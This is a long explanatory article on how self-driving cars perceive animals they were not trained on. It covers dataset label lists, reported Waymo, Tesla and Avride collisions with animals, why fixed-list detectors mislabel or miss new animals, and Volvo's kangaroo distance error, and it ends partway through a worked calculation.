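# Explainable AI and unfamiliar animals and objects on the road: how self-driving cars handle what they were not trained on

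## What does a self-driving car recognise, and what counts as unfamiliar?

A self-driving car uses software to do some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating, based on measurements from cameras and other sensors. Much of that software consists of neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. To make a network find pedestrians, a company records many hours of traffic, pays people to draw a box around every pedestrian in the recordings, and adjusts the network until its boxes match theirs. This works well for anything that appears in the recordings many thousands of times. But moose, loose horses, mattresses and peacocks also turn up on roads, and no set of recordings contains them all. Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of objects and events that are each very rare but together are not.

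An unfamiliar object, which researchers call an "out-of-distribution object", is of a kind that is absent from a system's training data or very rare in it. A self-driving car may still avoid such an object. If it doesn't, the reason is hard to find, because a neural network stores what it has learned as millions of numbers that people can't read like a written rule. Explainable AI is the branch of research that tries to make the decisions of such systems understandable.

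### Who is driving

How much a recognition failure matters depends on whether a person is supposed to be watching. SAE, the American engineering society whose scale the industry uses, sorts automation into six levels, from Level 0, where a person does everything, to Level 5, where the car drives itself anywhere and in any conditions. At Levels 1 and 2, the software can help by holding the lane or keeping a distance, but the person must watch the road throughout and remains responsible. At Level 3, the person may look away but must take over on request. *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles* (Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel, 2024) treats the driver as the fail-safe at Level 3 and below.

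Asking the driver to take over is a weaker fail-safe than it sounds. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) write in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a takeover usually takes a few seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels more than 80 metres in three seconds. The software must also register a difficulty before it requests a takeover, so an animal it has not detected triggers no request.

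In driverless operation (Levels 4 and 5), which includes robotaxis, nobody in the car has to be ready to take over, and the car must bring itself to a safe stop when something goes wrong. A Level 4 car drives only within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours its maker has approved. A company can therefore keep its cars out of areas where moose live, but it cannot rule out encounters with dogs.

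### One camera frame and one lidar sweep

Suppose a moose is standing beside the road ahead of a car with the sensors described in *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019). nuScenes is a public collection of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore that researchers use to train and compare their systems. The car has six cameras, each taking twelve pictures a second at 1600 by 900 pixels. It also has a lidar, which measures distance and shape with its own laser pulses, by day or night. The lidar spins twenty times a second and returns up to 1.4 million points per second, so one turn, or sweep, holds at most 70,000 points. The car triggers each camera as the lidar beam crosses the middle of that camera's view, so the picture and the points show the moose at almost the same instant.

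The picture records colour, edges and texture, but the car has to infer distance from it. The lidar points give distance to within about two centimetres and very little else, and they thin out quickly as objects get further away. Caesar and colleagues found up to 12,000 points on an object three metres away, but no more than about 100 on one at 80 metres. Commercial sensors reach further. Waymo (2021), the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, gives a range of 300 metres for its lidar and adds radar, which measures speed directly. As an example of where radar helps, Waymo describes a deer dashing out of a bush.

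In a modular system the frame and the sweep now pass through a chain of separate programs.

1. **Detect.** A network computes a set of boxes, each with a position, a width, length and height, and a heading. With luck, one of them encloses the moose.
2. **Label.** Each box gets a class such as "car" or "pedestrian". A fixed-list detector can assign only the labels on the list it was trained with. Usually one network detects and labels in a single step, so that an object resembling nothing on the list may get no box in the first place.
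3. **Track.** Another program links the boxes from successive moments into one object with a history, and works out its speed.
4. **Predict.** A forecasting program extends each track into the future.
5. **Plan.** The last program picks a path and a speed that keep clear of the forecast positions, and passes them on to the steering, throttle and brakes.

The label also matters after the second step, because forecasting programs learn how each kind of road user moves, mostly from data on people and vehicles. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) presents 250,000 short traffic scenarios in which a program observes five seconds of movement and forecasts the next six. The paper mentions pets among the things worth forecasting, but the five moving types in its data are vehicles, buses, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Erik Coelingh, a senior engineer at Volvo, told Smithsonian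 magazine in the mid-2010s (*Will Driverless Cars Mean Less Roadkill?*) that Volvo could make only a rough forecast from an animal's current position and speed, and had to assume that a standing animal would stay still.

Planning also depends on the label. In the same article Aaron Steinfeld, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described "cost maps", which record how bad it would be to hit each object nearby. A pedestrian or a lorry has a very high value on the map, while a squirrel's is too low to justify swerving. If the detector labels a large animal as something trivial, the planner could give it too low a value.

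An end-to-end driving model replaces the chain with one network that turns sensor input directly into a planned path, without needing a separate list of detected objects. Atakishiyev and colleagues explain that in a modular system an engineer can trace a fault to the program that made it, but each program's errors pass to the next and accumulate. End-to-end training adjusts the whole network towards the final driving task, which they consider an advantage in safety and efficiency, but it leaves far less to inspect. An end-to-end model might steer round a moose without having a category for moose. If it fails to, engineers can't check a list of detected objects to see whether the moose was on it.

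### Which animals are on the lists

The label lists of commercial self-driving cars are mostly private, but those of public datasets are available. Annotators often label animals in these datasets, but researchers then discard the labels.

The nuScenes list has 23 classes, including a single "animal" class for everything from cats to horses. Caesar and colleagues deliberately looked for animals when they chose which scenes to publish. For the detection task, however, they merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, which left ten: barrier, bicycle, bus, car, construction vehicle, motorcycle, pedestrian, traffic cone, trailer and truck. In the conversion table in the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020), "animal" maps to "void", along with debris, strollers, wheelchairs and ambulances. A detector can therefore lead the nuScenes ranking without ever finding an animal,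 because finding or missing one doesn't affect its score.

Later papers have also excluded animals. *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) used nuImages, a companion set of still pictures, and removed the "animal" class because animals occur so seldom in driving. *DrivIng* (2026), a new dataset with twelve categories of its own, labels animals but leaves them out of its detection task as underrepresented. A score based on a handful of examples would be mostly noise, but leaving the class out means that the published detection figures do not cover animals.

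Waymo's Open Dataset uses different lists of classes for different tasks. Its bounding boxes cover four classes: vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. In a subset of 100,000 camera images, annotators assigned every pixel to one of 28 classes, including "ground animal" and "bird". The 23 classes for lidar points include no animals, so a moose can be labelled as an animal in the camera images but not in the lidar data. For a peacock walking across the road, an annotator of the camera images would have to choose between "bird" and "ground animal". Waymo warns that the dataset is only a fraction of what it trains its own system on and does not reflect that system's full capabilities. The lists are therefore weak evidence of what a robotaxi can recognise, though they are good evidence of what academic detectors learn.

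Argoverse 2 has the most detailed list, with 30 categories. They include both "animal" and "dog", as the software documentation in py123d's *Argoverse 2* shows. Wilson and colleagues test detectors on the 26 categories that have at least 6,000 labelled boxes each, including "dog". None of these lists has an entry for moose, bear or peacock.

### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

When people say that a car "had never seen" an animal, they may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

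An animal may be missing from the training data. Volvo built its large-animal detection around moose, reindeer and cows, and the system struggled with kangaroos when engineers took it to Australia. According to the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars*, Volvo still had no reliable way to detect them after 18 months of study. Part of the problem was that a kangaroo in mid-hop looked further away than it was, then closer when it landed. More pictures labelled "kangaroo" might not have fixed this, because the system misjudged where the animal was as well as what it was.

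An animal may also be in the training data but rare. Dogs in Argoverse 2 are the clearest case, because they have their own label, appear in the training data and count towards the test score. Wilson and colleagues still found detection of dogs, strollers and wheelchairs poor, "despite significant amounts of training data". Their detector, from the early 2020s, had an average precision of 0.18 over all 26 categories, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by December 2022 another system on the same ranking had reached 0.46. The training data may also be less varied than its size suggests. Annotators drew boxes ten times a second in fifteen-second scenes, so one dog in view throughout yields 150 boxes, and a category could reach the threshold of 6,000 boxes with only forty animals, too few to represent the variety of dogs.

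The remaining case is a familiar animal in an unfamiliar pose or light, such as a moose lying down, a deer seen head-on or a horse at night. The training data include many examples of the animal, but few that show it this way. The nuScenes supplement gives a rough idea of how much night affects the detection of objects in general. On night scenes, the detection scores of two camera-based systems were 55 and 58 per cent lower than on the whole validation set (recordings kept out of training to test a system), and that of a lidar-based system was 36 per cent lower. Darkness cannot fully explain these drops, because lidar supplies its own light. Night scenes also contain few objects, those objects are harder to label, and only 11.6 per cent of the frames were recorded at night. These were also early systems. Still, the larger drops for the camera-based systems are consistent with darkness affecting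 cameras more than lidar.

On real roads, these cases overlap. A moose at dusk may be both rare in the training data and badly lit. If a crash report records only that the system "did not recognise the animal", readers cannot tell which of the two caused the failure.

### Moose, bear and peacock

Three animals will serve as running examples, because each strains a different part of the system.

A moose is tall and very heavy, with long thin legs. A car that hits one tends to knock the legs away and strike the body at windscreen height, which is why the animal is so dangerous to people. The legs return few lidar points and have a narrow outline, while most of the mass is well above the road. A moose is therefore a test of whether a system measures the whole obstacle or only the part that touches the ground. About a decade ago, Steinfeld predicted that large animals would benefit from the caution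 engineers build in for people, since cars would treat any large, soft object like a pedestrian.

A bear is dark and, on all fours, low. A camera picks up very little contrast between the bear and wet asphalt or a forest edge at night, and dark surfaces also reflect less of a lidar's light. The car may therefore have trouble detecting the bear, even before it has to classify it. A bear on its hind legs raises another difficulty because its outline resembles a person's.

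A peacock tests how much a car's recognition depends on outline. The same bird is long and low with its train folded, and a broad upright fan several times the size with its train raised. It also tests whether the car responds in proportion to the danger. A peacock is small and poses little danger to anyone inside the car, so braking hard for one on a fast road may cause a worse accident than the one it avoids.

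The available figures on the risk to people from collisions with animals are about ten years old and give only orders of magnitude. State Farm, an American insurer, counted 1.25 million collisions with deer in the United States in 2014, with damage of about $4 billion, as Smithsonian magazine reported. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety put deaths in collisions with wildlife at about 200 a year. These figures suggest roughly one death for every 6,000 collisions, though the two organisations were not counting the same thing. In Sweden, drivers hit a moose about 20 times a day, or some 7,000 times a year. Nearly all these cars had human drivers, so the figures can't be used to judge whether software does better or worse.

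### What explainable AI is for

Explainable AI includes methods that show people what a system's output depended on, and systems designed so that people can see this directly. Atakishiyev and colleagues divide the field in the same way. Some explanations come after the output, such as a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Others are part of the system's design, as when a driving model produces a manoeuvre and a sentence about it together.

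Engineers, passengers, drivers and investigators need explanations for different purposes. An engineer whose test car has driven at a moose needs to know which step failed and what to change. In a modular system, the stored boxes and tracks help because they show whether the moose had no box, the wrong label or a bad forecast. They do not show why the detector produced no box, because the detector is a neural network. People in the car need a much shorter explanation, and they need it sooner. A passenger may only want to know why the car has stopped on an empty-looking road, while a driver who is still responsible has to learn within seconds that there is something ahead that the software cannot handle. Investigators have to work from a damaged car and a log to establish a cause that will stand up before a regulator or a court. An explanation is useful to engineers and investigators only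 if it is faithful, meaning that it matches what actually caused the output, though a passenger may be content with one that only sounds plausible.

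## What has happened when automated cars met animals on public roads?

Automated cars have hit dogs, cats, deer, raccoons and at least one duck on American roads. Most of what the public knows about these collisions comes from crash reports that the companies running the cars must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. Platform Aeronaut, a website that tracks robotaxi fleets, republishes these reports. Witnesses, dashcam videos and local news supply some of the details missing from the reports.

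An automated car may hit an animal for one of four reasons. The system may never have detected the animal, or it may have detected it too late, when a better system would have had time to stop. It may have detected the animal promptly but been unable to avoid it. Or it may have mislabeled the animal and reacted as if it were something else. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs to know when the animal came into view, when the system first detected it, and what the system identified it as. Published reports rarely include any of these details.

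### Four collisions that made the news

On the morning of 21 May 2023, under a cloudy sky, a Waymo test car killed a small dog in San Francisco. The company's filing, which appears as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2023), gives a speed of 23 mph (37 km/h), with the car in autonomous mode and a test driver behind the wheel. Waymo wrote that the dog ran into the street in front of the car. Fudzilla quoted a version that names the place, Toland Street, a block from a Waymo depot. Waymo called the collision "unavoidable", as Popular Science reported in *Why are ‘driverless’ cars still hitting things?*

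Waymo's system detected the dog, according to an online account collected in *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (Tran, Parker and colleagues, 2025). Neither the car nor the test driver braked. At 23 mph a car covers about ten metres a second, so a dog that appears five metres ahead leaves half a second to react. Waymo has not said how far away the dog was when it was detected, and without that distance nobody outside the company can tell whether the system detected the dog too late or the collision was unavoidable.

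The 2024 Tesla case looks more like a failure to detect. An owner published dashcam footage of a Model 3 driving at high speed into a deer standing in the middle of the road. The owner said that Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. Neither the car nor the driver, who is supposed to watch the road while using the system, braked or steered away. Sayan Mitra, an engineer at the University of Illinois, told Popular Science that a small grey deer on grey asphalt, in line with the road markings, is hard for a camera to make out. He and William Riggs of the University of San Francisco both thought that the network might have been trained on too few images of deer from that angle. Both explanations are informed guesses by outsiders. The article gives neither the place nor the exact speed. Tran and colleagues describe two videos in which a Tesla hit a stationary deer at night,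 and the 2024 footage may be one of them. The car may still have detected the deer, since the San Francisco dog case shows that a car can detect an animal and not react.

The most famous victim is KitKat, a shop cat that a Waymo killed on 16th Street in San Francisco in late October 2025. Waymo has given two accounts that do not quite match. A spokesperson told TMZ that "a nearby cat darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away" (*Waymo Says Cat Darted Under Self-Driving Car Before Fatal San Francisco Crash*, 2025). In its filing with NHTSA, which Platform Aeronaut (2025) reproduces, Waymo described a slower sequence. At 11:40 pm, while passengers were boarding, the cat walked up from the pavement and sat partly under the front right corner of the stopped car. A pedestrian crouched and seemed to reach for it. The cat moved further under the car, the pedestrian stepped back, and the car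 drove off. Its rear right tyre hit the cat at 5 mph (8 km/h).

A human driver who saw someone crouching beside the front wheel might well have realised that something was under the car. The filing does not mention whether the system had registered the cat before it went underneath, or whether it interpreted the pedestrian's crouching as a warning. Riggs told Popular Science about a similar blind spot in a robotaxi from Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo, which had no camera looking underneath it when it dragged a woman about 20 feet in a 2023 accident. KitKat's death may therefore have depended less on whether the car could recognise a cat than on whether it could keep track of one that had gone out of sight. A news item in OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Involved in Animal Deaths and Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that new video of the death came out in December 2025, but street footage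 cannot show what the software had registered.

A few weeks after KitKat's death, another Waymo struck a small unleashed dog at Scott and Eddy streets in San Francisco. Hoodline (2025) reported that this happened at about 8 pm on a Sunday and that passengers heard yelps. A filing on Platform Aeronaut (2025) that matches the place and date gives the time as 8:17 pm and the speed as 20 mph (32 km/h). In it, Waymo wrote only that the front right side of the car made contact with a domestic animal in its lane, without saying whether the system had detected the dog or whether the car braked. The owners could not afford treatment and had the dog put down, according to the Swedish business paper Dagens PS (*Koppla husdjuren*). Dagens PS also reports disagreement over whether a human driver could have saved either animal, and says Waymo's position is that both appeared suddenly and from difficult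 angles. That position is hard to reconcile with Waymo's own filing about the cat.

### Wild animals and parked cars

Waymo's cars have also hit wild animals. In May 2026, a driverless one struck a deer in Burlingame, south of San Francisco, just after 1 a.m. Waymo wrote in its filing on Platform Aeronaut (2026) that the deer ran in from the right, but did not indicate whether the car braked. In January 2026, a Waymo near Austin slowed to yield to a raccoon but still hit it, according to Platform Aeronaut's copy of the report. The system had evidently detected the animal. On a San Francisco highway in May 2024, a test driver took over shortly before the car hit another raccoon (Platform Aeronaut, 2024), so it is unknown how the software would have responded.

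A self-driving car operated by Avride, a company testing in Austin, Texas, hit and killed a duck on 31 March 2026 (AI Incident Database, *Nesting duck near Mueller Lake Park, Austin, Texas*). A resident, Lewis Pierce, wrote that the car "didn't slow down or hesitate at all" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs*). He also said it had run a stop sign, which Avride denied, citing the car's data. Avride confirmed a "wildlife collision" to Axios (*Residents say self-driving car killed duck in Mueller*, 2026) and paused testing around the lake. The car was driving itself with a safety operator at the wheel, and the company replayed the scene several times in simulation, according to The Machine Record's *Mueller resident says an Avride self-driving car ran over*. Avride presumably knows from the replays whether its system detected the duck,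 but it has not said publicly.

Pets often come out from behind other vehicles. According to a Waymo filing on Platform Aeronaut, an apparent cat emerged from behind a parked vehicle on a narrow street in Austin in September 2025. Waymo described much the same thing in another Austin filing that month and in a Phoenix filing of May 2025, while the animal in its Tempe filing of January 2025 came through a gap in a queue of stopped cars. Better recognition would not have helped much in these cases, because the animals were hidden until the last moment. Suppose that a car reacts in half a second and then brakes at seven metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. It needs about ten metres to stop from 20 mph, and about 44 metres from 48 mph, the speed at which the car in Burlingame hit the deer. If an animal steps out five metres ahead, the car cannot stop in time at 20 mph,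 but at 10 mph it would stop in under four metres. Whether such a collision was unavoidable therefore depends on whether the car should already have been going more slowly.

The one detailed account of an evasive manoeuvre comes from Tesla. In September 2025, one of its robotaxis was approaching a green light in Austin when a dog ran into the junction from the right. Tesla wrote in a filing on Platform Aeronaut (2026) that the car slowed, steered left and slowed further, but the dog ran into the bottom of the front bumper. The impact pushed the dog into the path of a van, and it was later seen running behind the van.

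Braking for an animal also has risks. In December 2025, a Waymo in Phoenix braked and changed lanes for a dog, and another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. It was one of 78 crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment that Understanding AI reviewed in *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), and the reviewers thought the Waymo might have surprised the other driver. In Paradise Valley, Arizona, a Waymo was in a collision with an animal and then with an SUV after a cat crossed its lane, according to Platform Aeronaut (2025).

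### The collisions sorted by cause

In one of the last two filings, an apparent cat touched the rear of a Waymo in the Phoenix area in June 2024, according to Platform Aeronaut. The other involved a dog in San Francisco that August. The table groups the collisions by most likely cause and omits the dog in Phoenix, which the car avoided.

| Most likely cause | Car, animal and place | Speed | Time |
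|---|---|---|---|
| Never detected | Tesla, deer, 2024 | "high" | not given |
| Detected, but too late or unavoidable | Waymo, dog, San Francisco, May 2023 | 23 mph | 10:56 am |
| | Tesla, dog, Austin, September 2025 | 27 mph | 1:08 pm |
| | Waymo, raccoon, Del Valle, January 2026 | 49 mph | 3:02 am |
| Hidden until late, probably unavoidable at that speed | Waymo, domestic animal, Tempe, January 2025 | 21 mph | 4:53 pm |
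| | Waymo, domestic animal, Phoenix, May 2025 | 20 mph | 9:14 am |
| | Waymo, domestic animal, Austin, September 2025 | 16 mph | 2:45 am |
| | Waymo, apparent cat, Austin, September 2025 | 26 mph | 11:34 pm |
| No verdict possible | Waymo, raccoon, San Francisco, May 2024 | 61 mph | 11:16 pm |
| | Waymo, apparent cat, Phoenix area, June 2024 | 35 mph | 4:37 am |
| | Waymo, dog, San Francisco, August 2024 | 12 mph | 10:36 pm |
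| | Waymo, cat, Paradise Valley, May 2025 | 0 mph | 8:50 am |
| | Waymo, KitKat, San Francisco, October 2025 | 5 mph | 11:40 pm |
| | Waymo, dog, San Francisco, November 2025 | 20 mph | 8:17 pm |
| | Avride, duck, Austin, March 2026 | not given | not given |
| | Waymo, deer, Burlingame, May 2026 | 48 mph | 1:03 am |

No incident in the table has a wrong label as its listed cause. This is weak evidence that wrong labels are harmless, because the filings do not include the labels a system assigned. The best-documented case of a system changing its labels is the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and it involved no animal.

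Nine of the 14 collisions with a known time happened in the dark. Human drivers show a similar pattern. About 70 per cent of animal crashes in the United States happen at night, dawn or dusk, according to a study by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety that La Opinión summarised in *EE.UU. registra más de 350,000 choques con animales al año* (2026). Animals may be on the road more at those hours, so the sensors are not necessarily to blame.

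### Would a careful human have done better?

Calling a collision unavoidable implies that some comparison driver could not have avoided it either. Waymo has tried to make that comparison precise. Its earlier model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. Waymo (2022) explained that the model has no fixed reaction time. It measures reaction time from when events begin to contradict what the driver expects, and the driver responds faster to a sudden surprise, such as a car ahead braking hard, than to a danger that builds slowly.

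The Reference Driver (ReD), which Waymo (2026) developed with the Dutch university TU Delft, simulates a person's whole response, whereas NIEON mainly estimates when a person would react. ReD is based on active inference, a theory that treats driving as an attempt to keep surprise low. The simulated driver estimates what other road users intend and updates those estimates as the scene unfolds. As surprise builds up, it brakes, swerves or does both. It can also slow down before any conflict starts, which matters when an animal is behind a parked car.

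An engineer could judge the San Francisco dog collision this way by rebuilding the scene from the car's log and putting the simulated driver in the Waymo's place. If the simulated driver also hit the dog, that would give some support to calling the collision "unavoidable". If it stopped or had already slowed down, Waymo's software did worse than a careful human. KitKat's case would be a harder test because the simulated driver would have to keep accounting for a cat it could no longer see.

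Waymo's announcement mentions no animal case. The research behind it, *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025), tested the model on three conflicts, all between vehicles: a car braking ahead, an oncoming car crossing into the lane, and a car failing to give way at a junction. A dog doesn't move like any of these vehicles, so someone would need to give the model realistic expectations about dogs, and the verdict would depend on those expectations.

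*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared Waymo's software with NIEON, Waymo's own benchmark, in 16 simulated conflicts from reconstructed fatal crashes. The software removed 93 per cent of the serious-injury risk and NIEON 84 per cent. Kusano oversees safety data research at Waymo, so the company was testing its own product. Waymo has released the ReD research code for non-commercial use, which lets outsiders check the model, but they would still need the logs to check a collision.

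A careful human does not always save the animal either, so a good reference driver might hit the raccoon. In the AAA study, the most harmful event for car and pickup occupants killed in animal crashes was hitting a fixed object such as a tree in 33 per cent of cases and a rollover in 28 per cent. La Opinión therefore repeats the usual advice to brake firmly and stay in the lane.

### Encounters that ended well

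Cars also avoid animals, and successes outnumber failures in the videos that Tran and colleagues analysed. They searched YouTube and Reddit for encounters with automated machines and kept 39 videos and 11 discussions. Fifteen of the videos show road vehicles, mostly Teslas and Waymos. In several, a Tesla on Full Self-Driving slows, brakes or changes course for deer, bears or smaller animals. Waymo's cars appeared to detect dogs reliably, whether or not the owners were present.

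The labels on Tesla's in-car display were less reliable. The display showed a deer as a small bird, a large cat or a pedestrian. In another video, a Tesla drove around a dead animal that did not appear on the display. The display evidently does not show everything the car responds to, and a wrong symbol on it does not prove that the car made a wrong decision.

These videos cannot give a success rate, because the people who upload them choose what to show. Tran and colleagues reduced this bias by excluding promotional material and staged tests. But owners are still likely to post clips in which the car does something impressive or awful, and nobody posts a drive on which the car passed a deer that neither it nor the driver detected. Without speeds and distances, viewers also cannot tell a narrow escape from an easy stop. The videos do show that a Tesla can at least sometimes respond to a bear,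 but how often it fails to is unknown.

### What companies must report

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes on public roads that involve automation above Level 1 and cause, or may have caused, death, injury or property damage. At first any physical contact counted, according to IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers. Since 16 June 2025, companies may leave out some minor contacts that fall below set thresholds. Waymo reported the Burlingame deer collision in the five-day category because the car was towed, and included KitKat's death in a monthly report.

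The forms suit collisions between vehicles better than collisions with animals. KitKat's entry reads "No Injured Reported" because that field covers only people, and the cat's death appears only in the narrative. For the dog hit in August 2024, Waymo had to correct the "Crash with" field, which had not identified the collision as one with an animal. Until then, a count based on that field alone would have missed it. Tesla's account of the Austin dog became public only in March 2026, six months after the collision, when the company lifted its redactions.

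Hitting a small animal also barely changes a car's speed, so a collision that kills the animal can be almost imperceptible inside the car. Waymo (2025) examined three collisions with small animals and judged that each had changed the car's speed by less than 1 mph. This is expected, because a two-tonne car that hits a five-kilogram cat at 35 mph loses less than a tenth of a mile per hour.

Nobody can compute a sound rate of animal strikes per mile. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gives more than 220 million driverless miles to the end of March 2026, but the number of strikes is unknown because the reporting threshold changed partway through and some contacts may have gone unnoticed. Several of the known collisions also happened with a test driver on board, so they do not belong with the driverless miles.

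A comparison with human drivers would be even less reliable. The AAA Foundation counted 353,800 police-reported animal crashes a year in the United States from 2020 to 2024, with 277 deaths, as Potter reports in *Animals Are Involved In More Than 350,000 Crashes A Year*. State Farm's older estimate for deer alone was more than three times as high, which suggests that most crashes never reach the police. A person who runs over a cat seldom files a report, whereas Waymo files one for hitting a cat at 5 mph. Also, 62 per cent of the crashes in the AAA study were in rural areas, while robotaxis work mainly in and around cities.

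### Were any of these animals unfamiliar?

Most of these incidents did not involve unfamiliar animals. Dogs, cats and deer are among the most common animals on American roads, and a company that trains on American traffic will have recorded many of them. The deer in the Tesla incident may have been in an unfamiliar pose or light, as Mitra and Riggs suspected. Raccoons and ducks may be rare in the training data, but only the companies know whether they are, and the car near Austin did slow for a raccoon.

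None of the collisions involved a moose, a bear, a peacock or an exotic animal. Robotaxis have hardly driven where moose and bears live, so this is little evidence of how they would handle them. Volvo discovered its trouble with kangaroos in its own testing. There was no known case of a new kind in November 2026. California suspended Waymo's driverless freeway service that month over incidents such as a car entering a construction zone. The animal mentioned in SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026) was the San Francisco dog from a year earlier. Familiar animals are still difficult for automated cars. In October 2026, Elon Musk said Tesla's Austin robotaxis stop at 11 pm because of the risk to pets in the dark, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026).

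## Why does a system trained on a fixed list misread or miss a new animal?

A detector whose fixed list does not include moose either labels a moose as another object or misses it, depending on how the detector turns scores into labels. The scores in the next two examples are invented for illustration.

### A moose labelled as a horse

A detector's network computes a raw score for each label on its list. The score adds up evidence from the image, such as long legs, a brown flank or a long head, and gives more weight to the features that best separated the listed objects during training. A moose has many of the features that raise the score for "horse". If the training data contain no moose, training never penalizes the network for giving a moose a high "horse" score.

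Suppose the list is horse, cow, dog and pedestrian, and a moose gets raw scores of 4, 3, 1 and 0.5. Many networks convert such scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by their total, so the probabilities always sum to one. Here the results are 54.6, 20.1, 2.7 and 1.6, which total about 79. "Horse" gets 54.6 / 79, or 69 per cent, and "cow" gets 25 per cent.

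The 69 per cent is the share that "horse" gets on the assumption that one of the four labels is right, not the certainty that the animal is a horse. Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. If all four were six points lower, at -2, -3, -5 and -5.5, "horse" would still get 69 per cent, even though scores that low would indicate very little evidence for any of the labels.

In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) warn against using a network's raw output scores to detect its failures, because the network can be wrong with high confidence. One of their examples is a dog crossing the road in front of a system trained on Cityscapes, a public collection of street images. Cityscapes has no class for dogs, so every label the system can give the dog is wrong.

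### A moose that disappears

Other detectors score each label separately, with one yes-or-no score for "horse" and another for "cow". They convert each raw score s to 1 / (1 + e^(-s)), and the results need not sum to one. If the moose's best raw score is -1.5, its best converted score is 18 per cent. The detector discards every box whose best converted score falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 30 per cent, it discards the box around the moose, and the tracking, forecasting and planning programs receive no detection of the animal.

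Lowering the threshold to 15 per cent would keep the moose, but it would also keep every shadow, bush and roadside sign that scored between 15 and 30 per cent, and the car would brake for some of them. Engineers therefore have to trade missed animals against needless braking. An animal's box can also vanish and reappear between frames when its score is close to the threshold. A raw score of -0.7 gives 33 per cent and a score of -1 gives 27 per cent, so a small change in the moose's pose can move it across the 30 per cent threshold.

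Scoring each class separately preserves the information that nothing on the list fits well, which softmax discards. A detector with a simple threshold uses that information only to delete the box, but it could also use it to warn that the object is unfamiliar.

Softmax detectors can also miss the moose, because many of them include "background" as an extra option. If background had a raw score of 5 in the first example, it would get 65 per cent and "horse" 24 per cent. The detector would then classify the moose as empty road or forest.

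### How training turns animals into background

To a detector, background is whatever the annotators did not put a box around. During training, the network proposes many boxes for each picture, and the training program compares them with the annotators' boxes. If a proposed box overlaps a labelled object closely enough, the program adjusts the network towards that object's label. *PROB* (2022), a paper on detecting unknown objects, explains that the program counts a proposed box as background if it overlaps no labelled object.

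Suppose a training picture shows a loose horse that nobody has labelled because "horse" is not on the list. The network may well propose a box around the horse, which stands out from the road much as a cyclist does. The training program treats this sensible proposal as a mistake and makes the network less likely to repeat it. *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021) identifies this as one reason detectors that do well on their own lists do poorly on new objects. *Improving Open-World Object Localization by Discovering Background* (2025) describes the same fault in more recent detectors.

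Dropping animal labels from a driving dataset can train a detector to ignore animals, which is worse than not training it on them at all. The nuScenes detection task, for example, discards the "animal" boxes but leaves the animals in the pictures. Unless a research team also excludes those regions from training, its detector learns to treat the animals as background. If no moose appears in the pictures, the detector is never directly penalized for detecting one, but it may still have learned from unlabelled horses and deer to treat brown, four-legged shapes beside a road as background.

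A missing box is also harder to repair than a wrong label. Many detectors first propose regions of the image and then classify them. *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* (2022) points out that if the network never proposes the region containing an unknown object, the object cannot be identified later. Improving the classifier therefore does not help with a moose that the proposal stage missed.

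Researchers have tried several ways of removing the penalty. *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* cuts the labelled objects out of a picture and pastes them onto a background made from one small patch of the same picture. A patch that small is unlikely to contain an unlabelled object, so nearly everything treated as background really is background. Because the pasted pictures look artificial, the method also uses real ones. It found more unlisted objects than ordinary training did on several datasets, including Cityscapes.

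Another detector, OLN, learns to estimate how well a box fits an object instead of what the object is. *Exploring Transformers for Open-world Instance Segmentation* (2023) explains that OLN trains only on labelled objects, so it never learns to suppress unlabelled ones. The 2025 paper on discovering background does use examples of background, but only from regions that are almost certainly empty, such as plain stretches of surface. This worked better in its experiments than ignoring background.

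These results come from research image datasets, not from cars in traffic. A detector that no longer suppresses unlisted objects will find more moose, but also more bins, puddles and blowing leaves, and a later program has to identify which of them the car should brake for.

### Volvo's kangaroos

A detector can find an animal but misjudge where it is, as Volvo's did with kangaroos in mid-hop. The cars used the ground as their reference point for distance, according to Moscaritolo's mid-2017 story for PCMag. This explanation comes from press interviews with David Pickett, the technical manager of Volvo Australia, not from a technical report.

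A simple calculation shows how large such an error can be. Its figures are illustrative and are not Volvo's. Take a camera mounted 1.4 metres above a flat road, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, which fixes how large things appear in its picture. A point on the road appears below the horizon by a number of pixels equal to

focal length × camera height / distance.

For a kangaroo standing 30 metres away, the feet appear 1,000 × 1.4 / 30, or about 47 pixels, below the horizon. The software runs the formula backwards and correctly gets 30 metres. When the kangaroo jumps and its feet are one metre above the road, they are only 0.4 metres lower than the camera, so they appear 1,000 × 0.4 / 30, or about 13.3 pixels, below the horizon. The software still assumes that the feet touch the road, so it calculates a distance of 1,000 × 1.4 / 13.3, or about 105 metres.

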